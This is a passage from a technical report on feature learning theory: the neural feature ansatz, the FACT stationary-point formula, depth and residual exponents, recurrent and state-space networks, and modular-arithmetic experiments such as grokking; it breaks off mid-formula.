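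Weight sharing fits into the same algebra. $X$ and $\Delta$ get one row for each position in each example, and $R$ repeats an example's error at all of its positions. $K$ is still $\Delta^\top\Delta$ because it sums over positions, so the two second derivatives keep their form. Architecture enters only through $\mathcal{K}$, which now also compares gradients at different positions. Average pooling makes the gradients at different positions in an image alike, which brings $\mathcal{K}$ closer to the ideal case. In an attention layer, the gradient at one token depends on the other tokens, so the gradients can point in many directions.

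Researchers could test this prediction with little compute, because the early centred correlation depends only on the first gradient and on $K$ at initialization. They can calculate it for a convolutional, attention or recurrent layer before training starts. If two architectures give different values on the same data, the difference must come from their structure or initial weights, since training has not yet had any effect.

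The data can break the alignment even in a simple network, as Beaglehole and colleagues showed with artificial datasets containing two groups of examples, one labeled 1 and the other 0. Their network had one hidden layer of quadratic units. Its output is close to zero at the start, so the examples labeled 0 have no error and don't affect the weights. They still count in $K$, which averages over all the data. If they vary most in the directions where the other examples vary least, they cancel the other examples' pattern on the AGOP side, leaving that side close to the identity, while the pattern remains in $\bar W^\top\bar W$. The researchers used random matrix theory to predict the resulting correlations, and the predictions closely matched the observed values for four random versions of the data, with 1,024 each of inputs, hidden units and examples.

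The argument does not directly describe the end of training, because $K$ changes as the network learns. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so $\dot W$ no longer has the form $-\Delta^\top R X$. Beaglehole and colleagues leave adaptive optimizers to future work, a serious gap for transformers, which engineers usually train with Adam or a variant.

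### Depth and the exponent

Linear networks allow a result about the whole of training. In a network $f(x) = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 x$, the gradient is the same at every input, and the AGOP is $G = J^\top J$, where $J$ is the product of all the weight matrices. Tansley and colleagues prove that $W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}$ at all times under gradient flow if adjacent layers start out balanced:

$$W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} .$$

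Gradient flow preserves this balance because the loss depends on two adjacent layers only through their product $W_{l+1}W_l$. If $M$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, the gradients with respect to $W_{l+1}$ and $W_l$ are $MW_l^\top$ and $W_{l+1}^\top M$. It follows that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ and $W_lW_l^\top$ have the same time derivative, so their difference stays constant.

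Balance then collapses the product. With three layers,

$$\begin{aligned}
G &= W_1^\top W_2^\top (W_3^\top W_3) W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top W_2^\top (W_2 W_2^\top) W_2 W_1\\
&= W_1^\top (W_2^\top W_2)^2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1 W_1^\top)^2 W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^3 ,
\end{aligned}$$

and each further layer raises the power by one.

Ordinary initial weights are not balanced, and gradient flow alone preserves the imbalance. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks it in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The bound on the gap between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $G^{1/L}$ shrinks more slowly, as $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$, so deeper networks (larger $L$) may take longer to align. In experiments by Tansley and colleagues, deeper networks did take longer, and momentum sped up alignment.

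Those experiments used several linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer, with the AGOP computed for the linear part. Cosine similarity peaked at the exponent $1/L$ when the initial weights were balanced, and also when they were ordinary if weight decay was strong enough. In one network with five linear layers, the similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. Similarity can be high even before training when the exponent is small, because a fifth root makes eigenvalues much more equal, and two matrices that each have nearly equal eigenvalues look alike whatever their eigenvectors.

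The exponent also cannot be identified in a balanced linear network with a single output, because every layer has rank one and all powers of a symmetric rank-one matrix with a positive eigenvalue are proportional to one another. A test of the $1/L$ rule therefore needs several outputs.

The theory relies on the architecture in one step, where the loss must depend only on the product of two matrices. This fails if there is a ReLU between the layers. It also fails if the second layer is a convolution with a window larger than 1 by 1, because its patches combine the first layer's outputs at several positions.

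Queries and keys pass this test in a basic attention layer, since the attention scores depend only on $W_Q^\top W_K$. The balancing lemma comes from work on attention layers by Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, which Tansley and colleagues cite. For queries and keys, it implies that weight decay drives $W_QW_Q^\top$ and $W_KW_K^\top$ toward each other. The only remaining way to change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without changing the scores is to rotate both matrices together, which leaves $W_Q^\top W_Q$ unchanged. Weight decay thus fixes the neural feature matrices of queries and keys, which the scores alone leave undetermined. The argument doesn't apply to the many recent models that use rotary position embeddings, because these insert a rotation between the query and the key that depends on the distance between their positions.

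Tansley and colleagues also show that the function a nonlinear network computes does not determine whether the ansatz holds. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights $(1, 1)$ and output weight zero to their two-unit ReLU counterexample leaves the predictions unchanged but makes $W^\top W$ exactly proportional to the AGOP. In this case weight decay would work against the ansatz, because it would shrink the added unit and bring back the mismatch.

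Another of their examples shows that a network can predict well without its AGOP resembling the EGOP. The target is $\frac{1}{n}\cos(n^2x_1) + x_2$, and the network learns only $x_2$. Its average error is below $1/n$, but the cosine term it misses has a steep gradient. With $n = 10$ and $x_1$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the EGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(50, 1)$ and the network's AGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, a cosine similarity of 0.02. Satisfying the ansatz would therefore not ensure that the network had found the EGOP's directions.

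### Depth with skip connections and recurrence

It's less clear what $L$ should be in a residual network than in a simple chain, where it is the number of layers. The balancing argument still works for a linear residual network whose blocks compute $h + W_lh$, if every $W_l$ starts at zero and training follows gradient flow without weight decay. But it applies to $I + W_l$ rather than $W_l$, and the exponent for $W_l$ is different.

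Suppose the target multiplies one input coordinate by 4 and another by 9, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. All $L$ blocks then learn the same matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(4^{1/L} - 1,\ 9^{1/L} - 1)$. The table gives the exponent $\alpha$ for which $W_1^\top W_1 \propto G^\alpha$, with gradients taken through $W_1$ only.

| Layers or blocks | Simple chain | Residual blocks |
|---|---|---|
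| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

In a simple chain, the exponent goes to zero as layers are added, but in the residual network it levels off at about 0.36. The skip connections already carry the signal and each block adds only a small correction, so extra blocks barely change the exponent. The residual exponent also depends on the target, and with three or more coordinates no single exponent fits exactly in general. So $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, would be the wrong exponent for a ResNet or a transformer even in the linear case.

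A recurrent layer has no fixed depth, because the number of copies of $W$ between a hidden state and the final output depends on the time step. For a linear layer with a symmetric $W$, if every entry of the final state is an output, the gradient $k$ steps before the end gives an AGOP of $(W^\top W)^k$, so recovering $W^\top W$ requires an exponent of $1/k$. Summing the AGOP over time adds these different powers, and no single exponent recovers $W^\top W$ from the sum. The balancing argument doesn't help either, because it compares two matrices that gradient descent can change independently, while a recurrent layer reuses the same matrix.

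### An exact formula at convergence

The features at convergence theorem, or FACT, needs no assumption about depth, nonlinearities or initial weights. Boix-Adsera and colleagues assume only that training minimizes the loss plus an L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$, and that it has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of this total is zero. Write $h_i$ for the layer's input on example $i$, $\ell_i$ for the loss on that example and $e_i$ for the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to $Wh_i$. The proof takes four lines:

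$$\begin{aligned}
0 &= \lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i h_i^\top && \text{(stationary point)}\\
0 &= \lambda W^\top W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W^\top e_i\, h_i^\top && \text{(multiply by } W^\top)\\
0 &= \lambda W^\top W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top && \text{(chain rule)}\\
W^\top W &= -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top && \text{(rearrange).}
\end{aligned}$$

The right-hand side pairs each input with the gradient of the loss at that input, whereas the AGOP pairs the gradient of the output with itself. Multiplying by $W$ on the other side gives a matching formula for $WW^\top$.

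With shared weights, the gradient with respect to $W$ is a sum over positions as well as examples. The same four lines then give

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \left(W^\top e_{ip}\right) h_{ip}^\top ,$$

where $e_{ip}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $Wh_{ip}$. This extension is the report's own derivation, though it is a small step from the published theorem, whose only architectural condition is that $W$ acts by multiplying its input. Each term pairs an input with the gradient at the same position, so the formula has no cross terms between positions. In a recurrent layer, $e_{ip}$ must include effects on the loss through all later hidden states.

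The gradient $W^\top e_{ip}$ includes only the path through this $W$. This can be checked with a single weight $w$ that multiplies inputs 1 and 2 at two positions, with a skip connection, so that $f = w(1 + 2) + (1 + 2)$. With label 13, squared error $\frac{1}{2}(f - 13)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the stationary point is $w = 3$, where $f = 12$. The formula gives $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 9$, which equals $w^2$. The total gradient, which includes the skip connection, would give 12 instead.

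Many language models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute the final scores, so the formula needs a second sum for the second use. Batch normalization causes a more serious problem. If it directly follows a convolution, scaling all the filters by the same factor doesn't change the output, ignoring a tiny constant that the software adds for stability. The loss therefore has no slope in the direction of $W$ itself, so $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top\nabla_W\mathcal{L}) = 0$. Taking the trace of both sides of the formula then gives $\|W\|^2 = 0$, so no stationary point exists with nonzero filters. Training can still settle into a balance in which weight decay cancels the growth from gradient steps, but FACT does not describe that balance. AlexNet and the VGG networks without batch normalization would therefore be better tests of FACT than standard ResNets.

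### AdamW changes the condition

The standard optimizer for large transformers is AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient. It divides each entry of the loss gradient by $s_{ij}$, a running estimate of that entry's typical size, and then subtracts a multiple of $W$ that it has not rescaled. Let $S$ be the matrix of the $s_{ij}$ and $\circ$ multiplication entry by entry. If $S$ is roughly constant late in training, the average update is zero when

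$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\, S\circ W ,$$

and multiplying by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top (S\circ W) = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\left(W^\top e_{ip}\right)h_{ip}^\top .$$

If all entries of $S$ are equal, only the scale changes, which doesn't affect correlations. Otherwise the sum matches the reweighted matrix $W^\top(S\circ W)$ instead of $W^\top W$. For example, if the two filters are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, then $W^\top W$ is twice the identity. If typical gradients are ten times as large for the first filter as for the second, the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.77, even though training has converged. Adam with the L2 penalty inside the loss avoids this problem because its stationary points are those of the penalized loss.

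Boix-Adsera and colleagues reasonably defend their assumption of weight decay by noting that developers often pretrain language models with a fairly large amount of it. But AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, whereas the theorem assumes a penalty in the loss, and a language model that makes only a few passes through its data may be far from a stationary point. A low FACT score in such a model would therefore not be evidence against the theorem.

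### Tests of FACT

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and stopped when the training loss on a batch fell to 0.001. The table gives Pearson correlations with $W^\top W$ in the first layer. FACT is symmetric only at a stationary point, so they also tested a symmetric version, $\sqrt{\mathrm{FACT}\cdot\mathrm{FACT}^\top}$.

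| | MNIST, 1,000 examples | MNIST, 60,000 examples | CIFAR-10, decay 0.001 | CIFAR-10, decay 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.896 |
| Symmetric FACT | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Square root of AGOP | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.793 | 0.722 |
| Square root of equivariant version | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.797 | 0.714 |

FACT has a higher correlation than the AGOP everywhere except on the small MNIST set, where only the symmetric version of FACT does. The theorem guarantees that FACT's correlation is 1 at a stationary point, so a lower value shows only that training stopped before reaching a stationary point. The AGOP's correlations are more informative because no theorem guarantees them in these networks.

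In linear networks, FACT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 at every depth Boix-Adsera and colleagues tried, whereas the AGOP needed the exponent $1/L$. The network tests in the ICLR 2026 version also use fully connected networks, alongside experiments on kernel machines. The FACT theorem covers convolutional and attention layers, so measuring FACT in those layers is an obvious next step.

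FACT is much less useful during training. On CIFAR-10 its correlation with $W^\top W$ stayed low for most epochs and then rose sharply near the end. The formula divides by $\lambda$, which was 0.0001, so it works only when the average product of loss gradient and input has become comparably small. The ansatz is meant to describe networks that are still learning, and FACT cannot replace it there.

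### When the ansatz and FACT disagree

FACT also helps to explain why the ansatz so often works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compare the two for kernel machines whose kernel has the form $k(x^\top Mx')$. Write $z_i$ for $Mx_i$ multiplied by the example's weight in the predictor, and let $\kappa$ be the matrix with entries $k'(x_i^\top Mx_j)$, where $k'$ is the derivative of $k$. For one output, their formulas amount to

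$$\mathrm{FACT}\cdot M = \sum_{i,j}\kappa_{ij}\, z_i z_j^\top, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}(\kappa^2)_{ij}\, z_i z_j^\top .$$

As in the early-time argument, the AGOP has an extra factor of a matrix that compares examples. At convergence FACT equals $M$, so the left-hand expression is $M^2$. If $\kappa^2$ is roughly proportional to $\kappa$, as the researchers found for kernel machines on modular addition, then $M$ is roughly proportional to $G^{1/2}$. This gives a reason for the square root used in many experiments.

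The early-time argument instead gives exponent 1 in its ideal case. The exponents can differ because this argument holds $K$ at its initial value, while later layers adapt during training. For instance, in a balanced two-layer linear network, $K$ equals $W_1W_1^\top$, so $G$ becomes $(W_1^\top W_1)^2$.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a dataset to make FACT and the ansatz disagree. It has four input coordinates and the target $\tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, where $\tau$ is small. Almost every example is the same point, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. With a small probability $p$, each coordinate is instead 0, 1 or 2 at random. At the common point, the target has slope $\tau$ along $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no slope along $x_3$ or $x_4$, so the AGOP, which averages over the data, concentrates on the first two coordinates. The weights also have to fit the rare examples, where the larger term $x_3x_4$ matters. Weight decay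 favours the smallest weights that compute the function, and these put most of their strength on $x_3$ and $x_4$.

A two-layer network with quadratic units can provably have a cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and any fixed power of the AGOP that is arbitrarily close to zero, for suitable $\tau$, $p$ and $\lambda$. In one experiment, a network with ten hidden units trained for a million steps with $\tau = 0.02$ and $p = \lambda = 0.00001$. FACT reached a cosine similarity of 0.994 with $W^\top W$, while the AGOP stayed below 0.068.

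The dataset is extreme, but weight sharing could produce a milder version of the same imbalance. Most patches in a photograph may be plain background, and a few common words make up much of any text. If the output is even slightly sensitive to these common positions, they can dominate an AGOP summed over positions, even though rarer patches and words determine what the weights must compute. One could test this by computing the AGOP separately for common and rare tokens in a trained transformer and comparing each with $W^\top W$.

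## Recurrent networks and weight sharing in time

Run the recurrent update $h_t = \phi(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$ for three steps and compute one output, $f = v^\top h_3$. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$f = v^\top\phi\big(W\phi(W\phi(Wh_0 + Ux_1) + Ux_2) + Ux_3\big).$$

This is a deep network with three hidden layers, and researchers call the rewriting "unrolling". The unrolled network uses the same $W$ in every layer and takes new input at each one, whereas an ordinary deep network has a separate matrix for each layer and takes input only at the first.

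### The AGOP of an unrolled network

The formulas and examples in this subsection follow from the chain rule and the definition of the AGOP, not from a published paper. Let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$ at step $t$. The gradients with respect to the three states that $W$ multiplies are

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_{h_2} f &= W^\top D_3 v,\\
\nabla_{h_1} f &= W^\top D_2 W^\top D_3 v,\\
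\nabla_{h_0} f &= W^\top D_1 W^\top D_2 W^\top D_3 v,
\end{aligned}$$

and the AGOP is the sum of their outer products, averaged over examples:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{2}\nabla_{h_t}f(x_i)\,\nabla_{h_t}f(x_i)^\top .$$

The extra factors of $W^\top$ make the steps count unequally. With one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, $W$ is a single number $w$, and the three terms are proportional to $w^2$, $w^4$ and $w^6$. Their shares of the AGOP are:

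| $w$ | Last state, $h_2$ | Middle state, $h_1$ | First state, $h_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | 76% |

Over long sequences, even a small difference between $w$ and 1 has a large effect. With 100 steps, the last ten account for 88% of the total when $w = 0.9$, and the first ten account for 85% when $w = 1.1$.

The length of the sequence also changes the exponent that the ansatz needs. Suppose a linear network has $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$, so that it remembers one quantity and forgets another, and both entries of the final state are outputs. Then $W^\top W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ whatever the length, but the AGOP grows along the remembered direction:

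| Steps | AGOP | Exponent that fits | Cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.25)$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | $\mathrm{diag}(3,\ 0.33)$ | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 100 | $\mathrm{diag}(100,\ 0.33)$ | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The same weights therefore need a different exponent on longer sequences. The change barely affects the cosine similarity, because the remembered direction dominates both matrices.

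Most implementations set the initial state $h_0$ to zero, so $W$ multiplies a zero vector at the first step, and that step contributes nothing to the gradient that trains $W$. The AGOP still includes the output's sensitivity to $h_0$, which is its largest term if gradients grow backward in time. Leaving this term out gives a fairer comparison.

### A theory that covers recurrent and deep networks

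Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, study what changes when the layers of a deep network have to share one weight matrix. They use a mean-field theory, which replaces the many interacting units of a very wide network with their average behaviour. The theory describes the network at the end of training, but not how it changes during training.

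They assume gradient descent on the squared error, with weight decay and random Gaussian noise in every update. Training of this kind never settles on one set of weights. It ends up sampling weights $\Theta$ with probability

$$p(\Theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum (y - f)^2 - \sum_\theta\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2G_\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ runs over the weight matrices, $G_\theta$ is a variance set by the weight decay and $\sigma^2$ is set by the noise. This is also the answer that Bayesian inference would give, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and labels that contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The output weights have a prior variance of order $1/N^2$ for $N$ hidden units, instead of the usual $1/N$. With output weights that small, the hidden representations must change if the network is to fit its targets, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

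The theory then eliminates the weights and keeps only representational kernels, which measure the similarity between hidden activity for example $p$ at step $t$ and example $p'$ at step $t'$:

$$\Phi^{tt'}_{pp'} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(h^t_{i,p})\,\phi(h^{t'}_{i,p'}).$$

(In this notation $h$ is the activity before the nonlinearity.) Weight sharing enters in one place, the covariance of hidden activity under the prior:

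$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(h^t_p, h^{t'}_{p'}\right) = m_{tt'}\,w\,\Phi^{t-1,\,t'-1}_{pp'} + u\,X^{t-1,\,t'-1}_{pp'} .$$

Here $X$ is the similarity between inputs, and $w$ and $u$ set the prior variances of the hidden and input weights. In a recurrent network, $m_{tt'}$ is always 1, because the same random matrix is used at every time step and gives similar responses to similar states. In a deep network, $m_{tt'}$ is 1 only if $t = t'$, because independent random matrices give unrelated responses.

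### Where the two kinds of network part

When the input arrives only at the first step and the target applies only to the last, as in ordinary classification, Bauer and colleagues find a threshold in the strength of the target. Below it, the recurrent and deep networks have identical kernels and make identical predictions, although both have learned features. Above it, the recurrent network's hidden states at different steps begin to point in the same direction and one eigenvalue of $W$ separates from the rest, while the deep network shows neither change.

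For a linear network with three hidden steps, one training example and no label noise, they calculate the threshold exactly:

$$\frac{y^2}{u\,v\,w^2} = 8,$$

where $v$ sets the prior variance of the output weights. With $u = v = w = 1$, the transition comes at a target of about 2.8. At that point the variances of hidden activity at the three steps are 2, 4 and 8, whereas random weights would give 1 at every step. Feature learning has already made the later states larger without making them agree. Past the threshold, the similarity between neighbouring states grows as the square root of the distance from it.

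A trade-off explains this. A large target requires a large final state, which is improbable under the prior. If successive states lie along one direction, strengthening a shared $W$ in that direction helps at every step. Aligning the states has no such benefit when the matrices are separate, because each can amplify a different direction. However, random weights tend to produce unrelated states, so the states align only when the target is large enough.

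Bauer and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations:

- Linear networks with 2,048 hidden units closely followed the predicted transition.
- On a classification task with four perpendicular inputs and two labels, recurrent and deep networks grouped the examples by class in the same way. The groupings differed mainly in scale, even above the threshold.
- A nonlinear recurrent network learned to produce one cycle of a cosine over ten steps after a single input pulse. Its kernels approached the predicted ones as the network became wider.

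The largest difference in performance appeared when the target changed over time. In this task, a two-dimensional input rotates by a fixed angle at each step, and the training data include the correct output at only some steps. The recurrent network filled in the missing steps, and its $W$ learned the true rotation's pair of eigenvalues. The deep network's output fell back towards zero at steps without a target, even though its separate matrices let it represent everything the recurrent network can.

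The theory does not calculate $W^\top W$ or the AGOP, so it neither supports nor contradicts the ansatz. It does suggest measuring the feature correlation of $W$ as the target crosses the threshold. Ordinary cosine similarity would be a poor measure, because noise keeps most of $W$ random. For a random matrix with 2,048 units and $w = 1$, the Frobenius norm of $W^\top W$ is about 64. If training adds one direction with a squared gain of 10, well above the random maximum of about 4, and the AGOP lies entirely along it, the similarity is still only about 0.15. Centring would not help, since the random part comes from noise during training rather than initialization. Comparing the top eigenvectors would be more informative.

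The ansatz also doesn't distinguish between two recurrent solutions. Above the threshold, a linear network can keep its hidden state steady or reverse its sign at every step. Replacing $W$ with $-W$ turns one solution into the other and changes neither $W^\top W$ nor the AGOP. Bauer and colleagues exclude the alternating solution by adding a weak memory term early in training and then removing it.

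### What trained recurrent networks have in common

These predictions concern average behaviour in wide, mostly linear networks. In practice, recurrent networks trained on the same task can differ internally, and how much they agree depends on what one compares.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used the vanilla update and three gated cells (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), whose learned gates control how much of the state to keep. They also varied the nonlinearity, the number of units, the L2 penalty and the random seed.

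The geometry of the hidden states, measured by how well a linear map could align two networks' activity, differed systematically between cell types and between nonlinearities. The fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged or nearly so, were much more similar across networks. On a task that requires remembering three binary inputs, the networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable fixed points, with similar routes between them. This agreement is somewhat overstated, because the comparison discarded the networks (under 10% of the total) that had an unusual number of fixed points.

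The third task was to add up one of two noisy input streams and ignore the other. The vanilla networks did this with a single pattern of activity that neither grows nor decays (its eigenvalue is 1). Gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the sum over several patterns. Gradients persist through many time steps of backpropagation only along such patterns, so we expect the AGOP to concentrate on one direction in a vanilla network and to spread out in a gated one. A difference between their AGOPs would not show that the ansatz holds for one cell and fails for the other.

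The vanilla solution can also satisfy the ansatz without satisfying the canonical representation hypothesis. The network takes in the input along the left eigenvector $\ell$ and stores the sum along the right eigenvector $r$. In the simplest linear version, $W = r\ell^\top$, so $W^\top W$ and the AGOP are both proportional to $\ell\ell^\top$ and the ansatz holds exactly. The stored states lie along $r$, so the input-side alignment between representations and weights fails unless the two directions coincide.

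Maheswaranathan and colleagues also warn about similarity scores, because on this task untrained networks could resemble trained ones more than trained networks with different nonlinearities resembled each other.

### What makes networks agree

Later work measured what increases or reduces the variation. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks involving memory, comparison, rhythm and navigation. They compared the networks' dynamics up to a rotation, and their recurrent weights after matching the units as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when the length of the trials, or of the delays within them, was doubled.

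| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More hidden units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Stronger feature learning thus made the networks' computation more uniform while their weight matrices moved apart. Part of this increase in weight distance may reflect the size of the weights, because the measure corrects for the number of parameters but not for their magnitude, and networks that learn more features move further from their starting weights. The result for width depends on holding the strength of feature learning fixed, because widening a standard network can push it towards lazy training and make its dynamics less consistent.

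This variation is not evidence against the ansatz, which relates two matrices within one network. Reordering the hidden units reorders the rows and columns of both $W^\top W$ and the AGOP in the same way, so their similarity is unchanged. But a direction in one network's hidden state has no fixed meaning in another, so averaging the hidden-state matrices over networks makes sense only after aligning them. The input matrix $U$ is easier to compare across networks because they all receive $x_t$ in the same coordinates.

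Agreement between networks can also reflect the training method as much as the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes penalizing a new network when the activity of earlier networks linearly predicts its own. The resulting networks solved the tasks by holding information in changing patterns of activity instead of the usual fixed points, and some did better under difficult new conditions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that, even without such a penalty, the solutions to each task fell into a handful of types, which differed when the networks had to extrapolate. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss also developed several internal structures, though some features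 recurred across training runs. A feature correlation from a single recurrent network would therefore be weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

### Direct tests are scarce

Little published work tests the ansatz or FACT directly on recurrent or state-space models. The main exception is the *Science* paper's general claim about recurrent networks. Boix-Adsera and colleagues' network experiments on FACT cover only fully connected layers.

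FACT may suit recurrence better than the AGOP does, because it pairs each state with the loss gradient at that state. In a linear network with one unit, three steps, recurrent weight $w = 0.5$ and input only at the start, the states that $w$ multiplies are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The gradients at its output are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times the final gradient. The product of state and gradient is therefore 0.25 times the final gradient at every step, so all three steps contribute equally. With more units, the contributions can differ in direction, but they all have the same trace.

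Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained their networks with an L2 penalty and gradient descent with momentum, so these networks would be convenient for testing FACT, though one would still have to check that training had reached a stationary point. Huang and colleagues trained without weight decay, which makes their networks unsuitable for testing FACT, but one could use them to test the ansatz at several strengths of feature learning.

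State-space models need a different test. In Mamba, a state-space language model architecture, the matrix that carries the state forward is diagonal and changes with the input, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explains. Mamba therefore has no fixed hidden-state matrix whose $W^\top W$ could be compared with an AGOP, and a test would have to use the matrices that feed the state and read from it. The diagonal entries also stay below 1, which prevents the state from exploding and favours recent positions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar decay in training, with a factor of $1 - g$ for each step of distance, where $g$ is the value of a learned gate. At $g = 0.1$, the combined factor is 35% after ten steps and less than 0.01% after 100, and the AGOP would square it.

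## Controlled tests on modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic the useful features are known, whereas for photographs or text they are hard to specify in advance. Any architecture can also train on the same data. For modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and predicts the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$, written $(a+b) \bmod p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $9+5=2$. There are only $p^2$ possible pairs, so researchers can train on some of them and test on the rest.

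The usual input is a pair of one-hot vectors placed end to end. Mallinar and colleagues give the example of $1+2=0$ with $p=3$:

$$\underbrace{(0\ 1\ 0}_{a=1}\ \underbrace{0\ 0\ 1)}_{b=2} \;\to\; (1\ 0\ 0).$$

One-hot encoding makes all numbers equally far apart, so the input doesn't show that 4 is next to 5. It also leaves the EGOP undefined, because the target has values only at one-hot inputs, and infinitely many smooth functions with different gradients fit those values. A test on this task can therefore compare $W^\top W$ with the network's own AGOP, but not with the target's EGOP.

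(The worked examples and the formulas for idealized solutions in this section follow from trigonometry and the earlier definitions, not from a published paper.)

### Grokking

Networks trained on part of the addition table often reach 100% training accuracy while their test accuracy is still near zero. Much later, test accuracy climbs quickly to 100%, a delayed generalization called grokking. Fully connected networks grok as well as transformers, so the transformer architecture is not the cause. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers had suspected it was after grokking first appeared in a two-layer transformer.

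A popular explanation is that a network contains both a memorizing and a generalizing solution, and weight decay gradually favours the generalizing one because it needs smaller weights to produce the same output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this explanation correctly predicted two further effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalize.

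Mallinar and colleagues object that recursive feature machines (RFMs) also grok. An RFM has no layers, doesn't use gradient descent, and fits its training data exactly at every iteration. Its test accuracy still stayed near zero for about eight iterations before jumping to 100%. So grokking doesn't always require weight decay, although weight decay may still drive it in networks.

### Block-circulant features

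Mallinar and colleagues trained fully connected networks on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, using half of the possible questions. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. With 122 input entries, $W^\top W$ and the AGOP are both 122 by 122. After training, $W^\top W$ and the square root of the AGOP both had a block structure like the RFM's feature matrix:

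$$\begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top\\ C & A\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks $A$ compare values of the same number, and $C$ compares values of the first number with values of the second. In $A$, all the diagonal entries were about equal, and so were all the others. $C$ was approximately circulant, which means that each row repeats the row above it, shifted one place to the right and wrapped around at the edge:

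$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2\\ 2 & 5 & 1\\ 1 & 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

(Mallinar and colleagues also use "circulant" for matrices whose stripes run along the opposite diagonals.)

For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after the numbers were reordered. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 then amounts to adding their exponents, $3+2=5$, because $2^5=32$ and $3\times 4=12$ both leave the remainder 2. Listing the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition. The reordering applies to both matrices and doesn't affect the correlation between them.

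The Pearson correlations between $W^\top W$ and the square root of the AGOP were 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division. The networks started from PyTorch's default initial weights, which are less favourable than the tiny weights used in the main 2022 experiments. But at the reported learning rate, the strong weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to about 5% of their size over 50 epochs.

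The diagonals may also inflate these correlations. Suppose two such matrices have the same constant diagonal, unrelated stripes in $C$, and no other structure. If the entries of $C$ vary around zero by about 3% of the diagonal value, the Pearson correlation is still 0.95. Computing the correlation on $C$ alone would show whether the stripes match.

To measure how striped a block is, Mallinar and colleagues define its circulant deviation:

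$$\mathcal{D}(C) = \frac{1}{\|C\|_F^2}\sum_{d=0}^{p-1}\ \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{diagonal } d}(c - \bar c_d)^2 ,$$

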